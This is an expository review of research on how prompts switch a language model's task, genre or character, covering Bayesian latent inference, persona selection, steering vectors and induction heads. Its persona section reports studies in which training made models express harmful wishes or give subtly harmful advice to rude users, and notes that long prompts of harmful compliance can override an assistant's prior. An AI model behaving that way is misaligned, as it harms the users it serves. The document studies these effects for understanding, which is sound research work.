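# How context switches a language model's mode: Bayesian inference compared with induction heads, task vectors, implicit gradient descent and persona directions

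## What it means for context to switch a language model's mode

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its *mode* is the task, genre or character that its output follows, such as translating into French, writing a news report or speaking as a pirate. A few lines in the prompt, the text a user supplies, can change the mode from one request to the next. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same between requests, so the switch must come from how the same weights process different text.

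Researchers have explained the switch in several ways. In the Bayesian account, the model infers a hidden source of the text, such as a type of author, and updates that inference as more text arrives. Other accounts describe mechanisms inside the network: induction heads that copy earlier patterns, task vectors that encode a task, layers that act like a step of gradient descent, and persona directions in the network's internal space that set a character. These accounts came from different experiments, and it is not obvious which of them conflict.

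### A character, a genre and a task

Suppose a prompt lists N first-person statements by a keen reader, such as "Reading is an important part of my life" and "Time spent reading books is time well spent". The prompt then presents a new statement and asks whether the model would say it. When N is zero, the answer reflects the model's default character, usually a helpful assistant. As N grows, the answers come to match the keen reader's.

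Both statements come from a collection by the AI company Anthropic that has, for each of 99 characters, 500 statements that fit the character and 500 that do not. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, used it to measure how often Llama-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, gave the yes-or-no answer that fitted the character. Guessing would give 50%. With no statements in the prompt, the average was 65.5%. Three random statements raised it to 79.7% and ten raised it to 87.9%, but three that all fitted the character raised it to 91.5%. An instruction that only named the character lowered it to 53.9%.

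Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built a longer version from the same collection. They paired each statement in their prompts with the Yes or No that the character would give, and varied N from 0 to 128. They then measured the probability that the model assigned to the character's answer on a new statement. The character's answer was Yes for half of the statements and No for the other half, so always giving the same answer would do no better than chance.

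A prompt can set the genre in a similar way. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) recommended opening a GPT-3 prompt with a staged conversation between a teacher and a student to get patient, thorough explanations. They warned that merely listing those qualities might just as well produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker finds fault with everything the other says. Their advice came from experience, without measurements. They reasoned that the model's output reflects all the ways *any* person might continue the text, so a prompt that fits several genres can continue in any of them.

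The best-studied case is the few-shot prompt, which specifies a task with a few solved examples. After "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:" a capable model continues with "bad". *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar translation prompt, which pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then leaves "goodbye" for the model to translate.

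An example meant to set a language model's task can set a genre instead. When Reynolds and McDonell had GPT-3 translate from French to English, a bare format with no examples scored 33.3 on a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. Adding one example lowered the score to 27.6, and ten brought it back to 33.4. From the outputs, they concluded that GPT-3 had treated the single example as part of a continuing story.

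*In-context learning* is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the text in its prompt, with the weights unchanged. Many authors use the term only for few-shot prompts. Lampinen and colleagues define it more broadly, saying it can arise wherever seeing the earlier text, and not just the current item and its position, reduces an ideal predictor's average error. Their definition includes following instructions, role-play and working out what a pronoun refers to. They also point out that most theoretical and mechanistic research has covered only few-shot tasks. Findings from a few-shot task, such as producing antonyms, may therefore not apply to other kinds of in-context learning.

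### Inside the model

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic training consists of one exercise: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every possible next token. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

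P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Context enters to the right of each vertical bar, which stands for "given".

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens in between. Each token position has a running vector, i.e. a long list of numbers, known as the *residual stream*. It starts as a code for the token itself, and every layer of the network reads from it and adds to it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to a computer memory with addresses that components can read and write. Its value at one position after a given layer ℓ is a *hidden state*:

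h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J) + f(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ,1) to a(ℓ,J) are the outputs of the layer's J *attention heads*, and f(ℓ) is the output of a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. An attention head scores how well the current position matches itself and each earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to add a mixture of information from those positions to the current residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for each token, called its *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

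Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another, so on every account of the switch, any effect the N statements have on the keen reader's final answer must pass through them. Evidence that attention heads are involved therefore doesn't favour any account. To distinguish between the accounts, the evidence has to show which heads take part and what information they carry.

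A hidden state is also a point in a space that typically has thousands of dimensions, and a *direction* in that space is a way of moving the point. Much research assumes that some directions correspond to recognisable properties, so that the farther a hidden state lies along the direction, the more of the property appears in the output. Researchers commonly find such a direction by averaging the hidden states over prompts that display the property and subtracting the average over prompts that do not.

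In *steering*, an experimenter adds a direction to a hidden state while the model runs, changing h to h + m·d, where d is the direction and m is the strength. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler version in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added the average to the hidden states for prompts that contained a word and no examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, this produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) illustrates the idea with a vector from "hot: cold, fast: slow" that makes the model continue "good:" alone with "bad".

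In *ablation*, researchers disable a component to see what behaviour depends on it. They can replace its output with zeros, its average over other prompts, its value on one different prompt, or its value when the input is noisy. Ferrando and colleagues list two well-known hazards. Zeros and noise can push the network into states that never occur in normal use, so the resulting damage is weak evidence of what the component normally does. Later components may also compensate for the loss, making an important component look unnecessary.

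If adding a vector makes the model produce antonyms, the vector is enough to cause the switch, but ordinary prompts may cause it in another way. Ablating a component and finding that the switch no longer happens indicates that the switch normally depends on that component, though it may be only one of many involved.

### Function, algorithm and components

Someone who wants to know how the keen-reader prompt works may want any of three things.

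Someone who asks how context switches a model's mode may want the *function* from context to output, which gives the probability of Yes for every list of statements and every new question. A rule that got all these probabilities right would be a full answer without describing the network's insides, and behavioural experiments can test it. They may instead want the *algorithm*, the steps and intermediate results that lead to the probability. One possible algorithm keeps a running tally for each candidate character and revises it after every statement. Another stores all the statements and compares the new question with each of them at the end. The two could give identical answers every time. Or they may want the *components*, which are the heads and layers that do the tallying or comparing and the place in the residual stream that holds the result.

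This division comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, whose function is addition. We can know that the order of the items will not affect the total without knowing how the machine adds or whether it contains gears or chips.

The rival accounts of mode switching often explain different things. The claim that a model infers a hidden source mainly describes the function the model computes. Implicit gradient descent, the idea that attention imitates a standard training procedure, describes the algorithm. Induction heads are components that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a pattern. Task vectors and persona directions are harder to classify because they describe both what the network represents and where it represents it.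 Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks in general blur the line between algorithm and physical realisation.

So a researcher who fits a formula to the keen reader's answers and a researcher who finds a copying head in the same model may both be right. Their accounts are at different levels, and it takes an argument to show that they contradict each other. They can, because a model's components restrict the algorithms it can run, and each algorithm computes only one function. For example, if the keen reader's answers depended entirely on a head that could only repeat earlier words, the model could not also be weighing up statements with no words in common.

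### What an account has to explain

The amount of context needed to switch a model's mode varies a great deal. Bigelow and colleagues chose characters for which they expected 128 examples to be more than enough. Llama-3.1-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, needed only a few examples, whereas models with around eight billion often needed more. The models sometimes switched more sharply, or levelled off earlier, for characters that were already fairly likely, such as one interested in science. Some switches need no examples. In Reynolds and McDonell's translation test, a sentence announcing a masterful French translator scored 32.9, while ten examples in the format that OpenAI had used scored 27.9.

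**Whether the switch is sudden.** In the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, the probability of the character's answer changed slowly at first, then quickly around the 50% mark, and then levelled off. The softmax function can produce this seemingly abrupt S-shaped curve from a steady change in the logits. For example, if the logit for Yes starts 4 points below the logit for No and each statement closes the gap by half a point, the probability of Yes, counting only those two answers, is 2% with no statements, 12% after four, 50% after eight, 88% after twelve and 98% after sixteen. The shape alone therefore cannot show which account is correct. The published curves are also averages over 100 random sequences of examples for each setting, so they could conceal jumps that occur at different points in individual prompts.

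**Whether order matters.** If all the examples come from one source and none depends on the others, their order carries no information, and an ideal learner would ignore it. Real models are affected by it. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and others with half a billion to 27 billion weights, on ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy varied by about 2.0 percentage points (the average standard deviation) when a set was reordered, and by about 2.3 when it was replaced with another. The effect of order was small, but nearly as large as the effect of changing the examples, and for GPT-5-nano it was larger.

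Order has a different role when the source actually changes partway through. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on numerical examples of linear and quadratic functions, then tested them on prompts that began with one kind and switched to the other. The more linear examples came first, the worse the quadratic predictions were. Further quadratic examples improved these predictions, with diminishing returns. In the keen-reader example, this would be like twenty statements by the reader followed by five from someone who hates books. No training sequence had contained a switch, so even an ideal learner with that experience would have had no reason to expect one, and the stickiness is not necessarily irrational. Rød and colleagues add that their results are not a quantitative claim about leading models.

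Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, distinguish *skill recognition*, in which the model selects a pattern it met in training, from *skill learning*, in which it fits a new one to the examples. Translation has to be largely recognition because, as Reynolds and McDonell argued, a handful of sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French vocabulary. The examples can only point to knowledge that the weights already hold. Other cases are less clear. Bigelow and colleagues scrambled the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news. Llama-3.1-8B took up the scrambled labels, but it needed far more examples than it needed for a character. It may have learned something new, or it may have met enough perverse labelling in training to recognise another case once the evidence was strong enough.

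A theory that explains the switch by evidence in the text must also explain why adding a vector to the model's activations can have the same effect. When Bigelow and colleagues steered towards a character, the whole S-shaped curve moved to the left, so fewer examples were needed. Steering away from the character moved it to the right. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports a similar S-shaped curve as steering strength increases, for the concepts of depression, joy and evil. However, at very large strengths, the answers in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments fell back to chance, even after long runs of examples, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

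## The Bayesian account: context as evidence about a hidden source

Language models learn from documents by many kinds of writers, and few of the documents are labeled with the kind of writer. But the next word still depends on who is writing and what they are writing. For example, "creaked" is much more likely to follow "The door" in a ghost story than in a news report. According to the Bayesian account, context switches a model's mode because the earlier text is evidence about a *latent variable*, an unobserved cause of the text such as its genre, author, task or character, and the model's output depends on which causes are probable given that evidence.

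### Updating on clues

The central formula gives the *posterior predictive*, which is the probability of the next token given everything in the context:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | z, context) × p(z | context)

The sum runs over every possible value z of the latent variable. The factor p(next | z, context) is the probability that source z would write this token next. It depends on the context as well as on z, because even a writer known to write ghost stories chooses each word to fit the current sentence. The factor p(z | context) is the *posterior*, the probability of source z given the text so far. The sum is therefore an average of the sources' predictions, weighted by the probability of each source, so the model does not have to choose one source.

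Bayes' rule supplies the posterior:

p(z | context) = p(z) × p(context | z) / p(context)

Here p(z) is the *prior*, the probability of the source before any text has appeared, and p(context | z) is the *likelihood*, the probability that this source would have produced this text. The denominator makes the posteriors add up to one. When only two sources A and B are in play, it is easier to work with *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The denominator cancels, and independent clues simply add:

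log odds after the clues = log [p(A) / p(B)] + Σ log [p(clue | A) / p(clue | B)]

Suppose that 5% of documents are ghost stories and 95% are news reports, and that each clue in the prompt is three times as likely in a ghost story. The odds of a ghost story start at 1 to 19, and each clue triples them. Suppose also that "creaked" follows "The door" 20% of the time in ghost stories and 1% of the time in news reports.

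| Clues | Odds, ghost story to news | Log odds | Probability of ghost story | Probability of "creaked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | −2.94 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | −1.85 | 14% | 4% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | −0.75 | 32% | 7% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 0.35 | 59% | 12% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 1.45 | 81% | 16% |
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 2.55 | 93% | 19% |

Every clue adds the same 1.1 to the log odds, yet the first raises the probability of a ghost story by 9 percentage points, the third by 27 and the fifth by 12. The probability therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which looks like a switch even though the evidence accumulates steadily. The Bayesian account gives a reason why the logits behind this S-shaped curve should change steadily, because independent clues add up on the log scale.

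Generated text can exaggerate the effect, because a word the model picks by chance joins the context and can settle the genre. After three clues, the odds of a ghost story are still close to even, at 27 to 19. If the model then happens to pick "creaked", which is 20 times as likely in a ghost story, the odds rise to 540 to 19, or 97%.

A few more clues can make up for a much lower prior. A genre a hundred times rarer, at 0.05% of documents, needs seven such clues to pass 50%, where the original needed three. One strong clue can shift the probability as much as many weak ones, which may be why an announcement such as "what follows is by a masterful French translator" can replace a list of examples.

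### Why training would produce such a predictor

Training could lead a language model to make Bayesian predictions even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. At each token, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If the documents come from a mixture of sources, the true probability of the next token is the posterior predictive, so a model that minimised the loss perfectly would match the formula whatever its internal mechanism.

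Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, work this out for prompts made of numerical examples, where the penalty is the squared error. The best possible prediction is then the average over the posterior, and the total error splits exactly in two:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

Better training can shrink the Bayes gap, which is the average squared distance between the trained model's answer and the ideal one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal predictor, so only more context can reduce it. When the prompt could come from several types of task, the probability of the wrong types falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each example favours the right type on average. Wakayama and Suzuki conclude that tests with few examples mainly measure whether a model can tell tasks apart, and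 that tests with longer prompts measure learning within the task.

Training also favours models that identify the source quickly. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalties summed over a sequence equal the length of a compressed copy of it, under a scheme that encodes each item using a predictor fitted to the items before it. If a model needs fifty examples to recognise a task, its bad guesses along the way all add to that sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the result "amortized" inference, meaning that the rule is worked out once, during training, and reused for every later prompt. The reused rule carries the assumptions of the training mixture.

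In small experiments where researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer, trained transformers come very close to it. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built tasks with a known posterior and too many possible cases to memorise. Small transformers matched the posterior to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, while feed-forward networks of similar capacity, which lack attention, had errors orders of magnitude larger. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. Its error closely followed that of the ideal predictor for the mixture, and after a few examples it approached that of a predictor given the type of function in advance.

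These results concern networks tested on the kind of data they trained on. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) reviews the research and notes that transformers depart from the Bayesian rule on data from outside the families they trained on. Few-shot prompts to a language model are data of this kind, since hardly any web page consists of unrelated solved examples in a row.

### When the right concept wins

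Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) addressed this mismatch in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their running example is the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Biographies in the training data go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, not from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable under every source the model has learned. A standard theorem that the posterior settles on the right source therefore does not apply, because it usually assumes the data come from one of those sources.

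In their model of pretraining, each document has a latent *concept*, such as the format of a short biography. The concept fixes a hidden Markov model, a simple text generator that moves through a series of unseen states and emits a token from each. The concept determines how likely each state is to follow each other state. A prompt consists of n examples, each k tokens long and generated under one shared concept θ*, with a separator such as a line break between them. For any rival concept θ, Xie and colleagues define the average log-likelihood ratio per example:

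r(θ) = (1/n) × log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

The rival's posterior weight relative to the right concept is proportional to exp(n × r(θ)). If r(θ) settles at a negative number, this weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, just as the news report became less probable in the ghost-story example.

Two things contribute to r(θ). Within an example, each token tends to favour the right concept, by an average amount called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At the boundaries, the unnatural jump from one example to the next may happen to look less absurd under the wrong concept. The right concept wins if, against every rival, the signal exceeds the worst the boundaries can do:

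KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > boundary error at the start + boundary error at the separator

When this condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. Longer examples help because they add terms to the left side of the condition and none to the right. Every token in an example contributes a term, so the names in the prompt are evidence for the biography format, as are the nationalities. Where two concepts are too similar for the condition to hold, confusing them adds little error because they predict nearly the same thing. Xie and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that the excess error in this case has a bound that shrinks as the examples get longer.

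The theorem makes the generous assumptions that the model fits the training distribution perfectly and that the training data contained the prompt's concept. It guarantees only that the top answer is right in the limit, not that the probabilities follow Bayes' rule at every step.

To test whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated GINC, a dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens drawn from an equal mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, and tested them on prompts with 0 to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of 10 tokens each, a 4-layer transformer scored 60.2%, a 12-layer one 81.2%, a 16-layer one 84.7% and an LSTM 95.8%.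 The LSTM may have done better because it resembles a hidden Markov model. Its result also shows that latent inference does not require attention heads.

When Xie and colleagues trained a model on a single concept, extra examples in the prompt stopped helping because there was nothing to infer. They also didn't help after training on random token transitions, even though the model had seen every possible transition. Variety alone was therefore not enough, and the training documents needed a consistent hidden cause. The model also failed on prompts from five new concepts, as Bayes' rule implies, because no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero.

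Other results fit the Bayesian account less well. The 12-layer and 16-layer transformers had the same loss on held-out training-style documents, 1.33, but different accuracy on prompts. A theory based only on the training distribution cannot explain that difference. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. An exact predictor might also show some of this variation, because examples in one text are not independent under a hidden Markov model, but the accuracy figures are not enough to tell how much comes from the network's own errors. In a variant of GINC with more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the odd format of the prompt is at first a distraction. GPT-3's translations showed the same dip after a single example.

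### From concepts to characters

A concept in GINC is a table of probabilities. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that the useful latent variables for human text include the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. He claimed that models sometimes form partial representations of these while predicting text, and that the representations then cause what the model writes, much as an author's intentions would.

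Andreas's demonstration used a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, A, another third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten propositions by one unnamed author. An LSTM trained on these articles could not have learned a single consistent set of propositions, because the articles contradicted each other. But a linear classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. If the two sets are the same size and do not overlap, the best possible guess from five propositions would be right 97.9% of the time, because an author who believes both sets will occasionally state five propositions from only one of them. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote A-type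 propositions 89% of the time.

Andreas's evidence for large models included TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, but each changed the apparent author, and the model gave different factual answers as a result. Even with the Professor Smith prompt, 42% of answers were untruthful, and Andreas described the representations found so far as narrow slices that serve particular tasks.

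Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. An assistant starts as a *base model*, which pretraining has taught only to continue documents. *Post-training* then adjusts its weights on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. In their view, pretraining teaches the model a distribution over *personas*, the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, and post-training shifts that distribution towards personas that would give the responses it is trained on. They think the finished assistant's behaviour comes largely from the resulting Assistant persona.

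On this account, behaviour is evidence about who is speaking. Given a training example with request x and response y, Marks and colleagues recommend asking what sort of character would say y in reply to x. Developers have found that a model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests may go on to express a wish to harm people, even though the code expresses no such wish. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on the code raises the probability of malicious personas in general. If the request explicitly asks for insecure code, an obliging programmer would give the same response, and the broader misbehaviour does not appear. Marks and colleagues compare this with a child who learns one thing from praise for bullying and another from praise for playing a bully in a school play. The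 contrast between the two training setups strongly supports the account, because the output is the same in both and only what it implies about the speaker differs.

### Evidence in the prompt and evidence in training

Marks and colleagues describe both prompts and training data as evidence. Evidence in a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the current conversation, while evidence in training changes the weights, and so changes the prior with which every later conversation starts. For example, a long prompt in which the Assistant complies with one harmful request after another can outweigh that prior for the length of the conversation, but post-training on the same exchanges would change the prior itself.

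The theoretical case is also much stronger for prompts than for fine-tuning. The argument from next-token prediction and Xie and colleagues' theorem both concern a trained model reading text. Neither establishes that adjusting weights on new examples amounts to applying Bayes' rule to characters. Marks and colleagues judge a strict version of that idea, which they call "fine-tuning = conditioning", somewhat too strong for the evidence.

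Experiments on training give this account mixed support. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, extracted early in pretraining, still steer the model after post-training, as expected if post-training selects among existing characters. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers wrote an assistant character into the pretraining data, and the finished assistant cited articles of its written constitution that had been left out of post-training. However, the fall in its rate of misaligned behaviour depended on post-training data that matched the pretraining character.

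Marks and colleagues cite a finding by Tice and colleagues that including more descriptions of badly behaved AI in pretraining makes the assistant behave worse. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result from adding the same documents between pretraining and post-training. The documents worsened behaviour in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning and did not extend to more realistic tests. A Bayesian could explain the fading by saying that later evidence outweighed earlier evidence, but that would not explain why the effect was so narrow to begin with.

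The Bayesian account has a harder time explaining a result from *Story Imprinting* (2026), in which researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write 6,000 short stories about people giving each other advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character starts to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After this training, the Assistant also gave subtly harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations when the user was rude, but never when the user was polite. *Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with the persona selection model, since no story was about an AI. Writing a story on request is also normal for a helpful assistant, so it should be weak evidence that the assistant is spiteful.

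A second experiment in the paper suggests how the Bayesian account might still hold. The stories gave helpful characters one quirk, such as talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters another, such as talking about crows. The Assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. When a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, made the same model dismissive, the dismissive characters' quirk became the more common one. Training had apparently changed p(next | z, context), which describes what a helpful or dismissive person does, while the prompt still determined which z applied. The model can therefore still be inferring z from the prompt, but training must do more than choose among characters the model already had.

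### How complete the persona model is

Marks and colleagues are "overall unsure" how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like a neutral simulator, and only the character it simulates pursues goals. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part. In between, some simple learned mechanism might choose among personas in a way that serves an aim none of them has, such as keeping the user engaged.

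One experiment by Marks and colleagues is evidence against the view that a post-trained model merely predicts text. They wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a task the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a harmful one. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. If the post-trained model were only predicting what a user would write, there would be no reason for it to favour the outcome the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes, but do not choose between them.

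They also mention studies that found internal features specific to post-trained models, under 1% of the total in one case. They warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is. When an assistant contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, or obeys a string of gibberish, they suggest that the network is simulating the Assistant badly. This may be true, but a theory that can explain failures as bad simulation needs an independent way to identify bad simulation.

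### What a Bayesian is committed to

If the Bayesian account applies to prompts, a clue's weight should depend on how much likelier it is under one source than another. A hundred statements that every character would make should change nothing, and repeating one statement should count for much less than adding a new one. When independent clues come from one source, their effects should add on the log-odds scale, whatever their order, as they do in the *belief dynamics* model that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to their switching curves.

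The same posterior must also govern everything the model predicts. If five clues have made a ghost story 93% probable, the model should give that possibility 93% of the weight when it predicts the verbs, the fate of the characters and the answer to a direct question about the genre. Researchers can test whether separate predictions imply the same posterior, and a mismatch would be evidence against a single inference behind them.

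Evidence can't raise the probability of a task that the prior rules out. If a model succeeds at an apparently new task, a Bayesian must therefore hold that the model already gave it some probability, perhaps as a new combination of familiar parts. Elmoznino and colleagues found a task that seems to have fallen outside the prior of GPT-4, a model from 2023. They gave it a description and examples of a task based on the code-breaking game Mastermind. It predicted the answers worse than a rule that only counted how often each answer had appeared, while a small transformer trained on such games did far better. But if GPT-4 had succeeded, a Bayesian could have explained that too, by saying that Mastermind was in the prior.

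The main danger of that flexibility is that almost any response to context can look like Bayesian updating if the latent variables, priors and likelihoods can be chosen freely. For example, Llama-2 matched a character less often when an instruction named that character than when it had no instruction, but one could still explain this by supposing that such instructions are weak or misleading evidence in the training data. The account becomes testable when these choices are fixed in advance, for example by using a synthetic dataset with known sources, or by fitting a prior and likelihood on some prompts and using them to predict responses to others.

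The formula specifies a function but not the algorithm that computes it, so a network could satisfy it without storing a probability for any source. Andreas makes stronger claims, which require the network to contain a representation of the text's author that changes the output when an experimenter changes it. A proponent of the Bayesian account who adopts these claims has to find that representation.

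## Induction heads: switching by copying earlier patterns

A language model could continue a prompt full of pirate talk in the same voice even if nothing in the network represents a pirate. The prompt already contains a pirate's words, so the network could repeat them where they fit. *Induction heads* copy in this way by predicting whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current pattern.

### Two heads and one match

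Given the tokens "the grey heron saw the grey", a model with an induction head will assign a high probability to "heron" as the next token. This requires two attention heads in different layers.

The earlier head is a *previous-token head*. At each position, it attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The hidden state at "heron" then encodes both the current token, "heron", and the one before it, "grey".

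| Position | Token | Predecessor, added by the first head | Does the predecessor match the current token, "grey"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | none | no |
| 2 | grey | the | no |
| 3 | heron | grey | yes |
| 4 | saw | heron | no |
| 5 | the | saw | no |
| 6 | grey (current) | the | no |

The induction head is in a later layer. At the final "grey", it compares the current token with the predecessor recorded at each position. Only position 3 matches, so it gets nearly all the attention. The head then copies the token there, "heron", by raising its logit. If the model writes "heron", the next match is at "saw", and copying can continue through the rest of the phrase.

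The circuit needs two layers because the induction head matches on each token's predecessor, which an earlier layer must first record. It works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified these heads by giving models a sequence of random tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of different wiring in GPT-2, where the earlier head seems to pass on the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the next position.

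### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and neither change happened in one-layer models.

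Individual predictions also changed as expected from copying. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model got better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage. But it got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads caused the improvement by altering the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it sooner. The team also removed heads one at a time and found that induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models.

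"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls its ablation evidence "only suggestive" for models that also have feed-forward blocks, as ordinary language models do. Removing a head from these models also disrupts whatever later blocks compute from its output, so the damage is a poor measure of the head's own contribution. The paper has no ablations for its full-scale models, and only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. The timing might also have another explanation, because if the models were learning at that point to combine heads across layers, many other circuits could have formed alongside the induction heads.

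### Removing the heads, and encouraging them

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran ablations on larger models in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They scored every head in Llama-3-8B on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with each head's average output over other text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

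One task was to label a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it was random. Another was to label pairs of words by their categories, such as fruit and animal versus furniture and profession. The labels had no inherent meaning, so the model had to rely on the examples. Guessing would score 50%.

| Accuracy with ten examples | Intact model | Without 1% of heads, induction | Without 1% of heads, random | Without 3% of heads, induction | Without 3% of heads, random |
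|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads running but blocked their attention to the tokens that induction would pick out. With 1% of heads blocked in this way, accuracy on repeated letters fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. The induction pattern itself therefore seems to matter, not just other functions of the same heads. Removing heads had a smaller effect in a larger model, InternLM2-20B, where accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.4% without 1% of its induction heads and to 86.9% without random heads.

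The effect extended to ordinary classification, except for hate speech detection. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing 1% of its induction heads cut the benefit of having ten examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Crosbie and Shutova point out that such experiments can show that induction heads matter but can't rule out a role for other components.

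If these heads drive few-shot learning, encouraging them during training might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. They mixed short strings of random tokens into the training text, each followed immediately by a copy of itself, and used the same total computation as for models trained on natural text alone. At the two smaller sizes, induction activity appeared two or three layers earlier in the network. But few-shot scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. At 0.5 billion weights, the average was 23.9 with the copied strings and 23.6 without.

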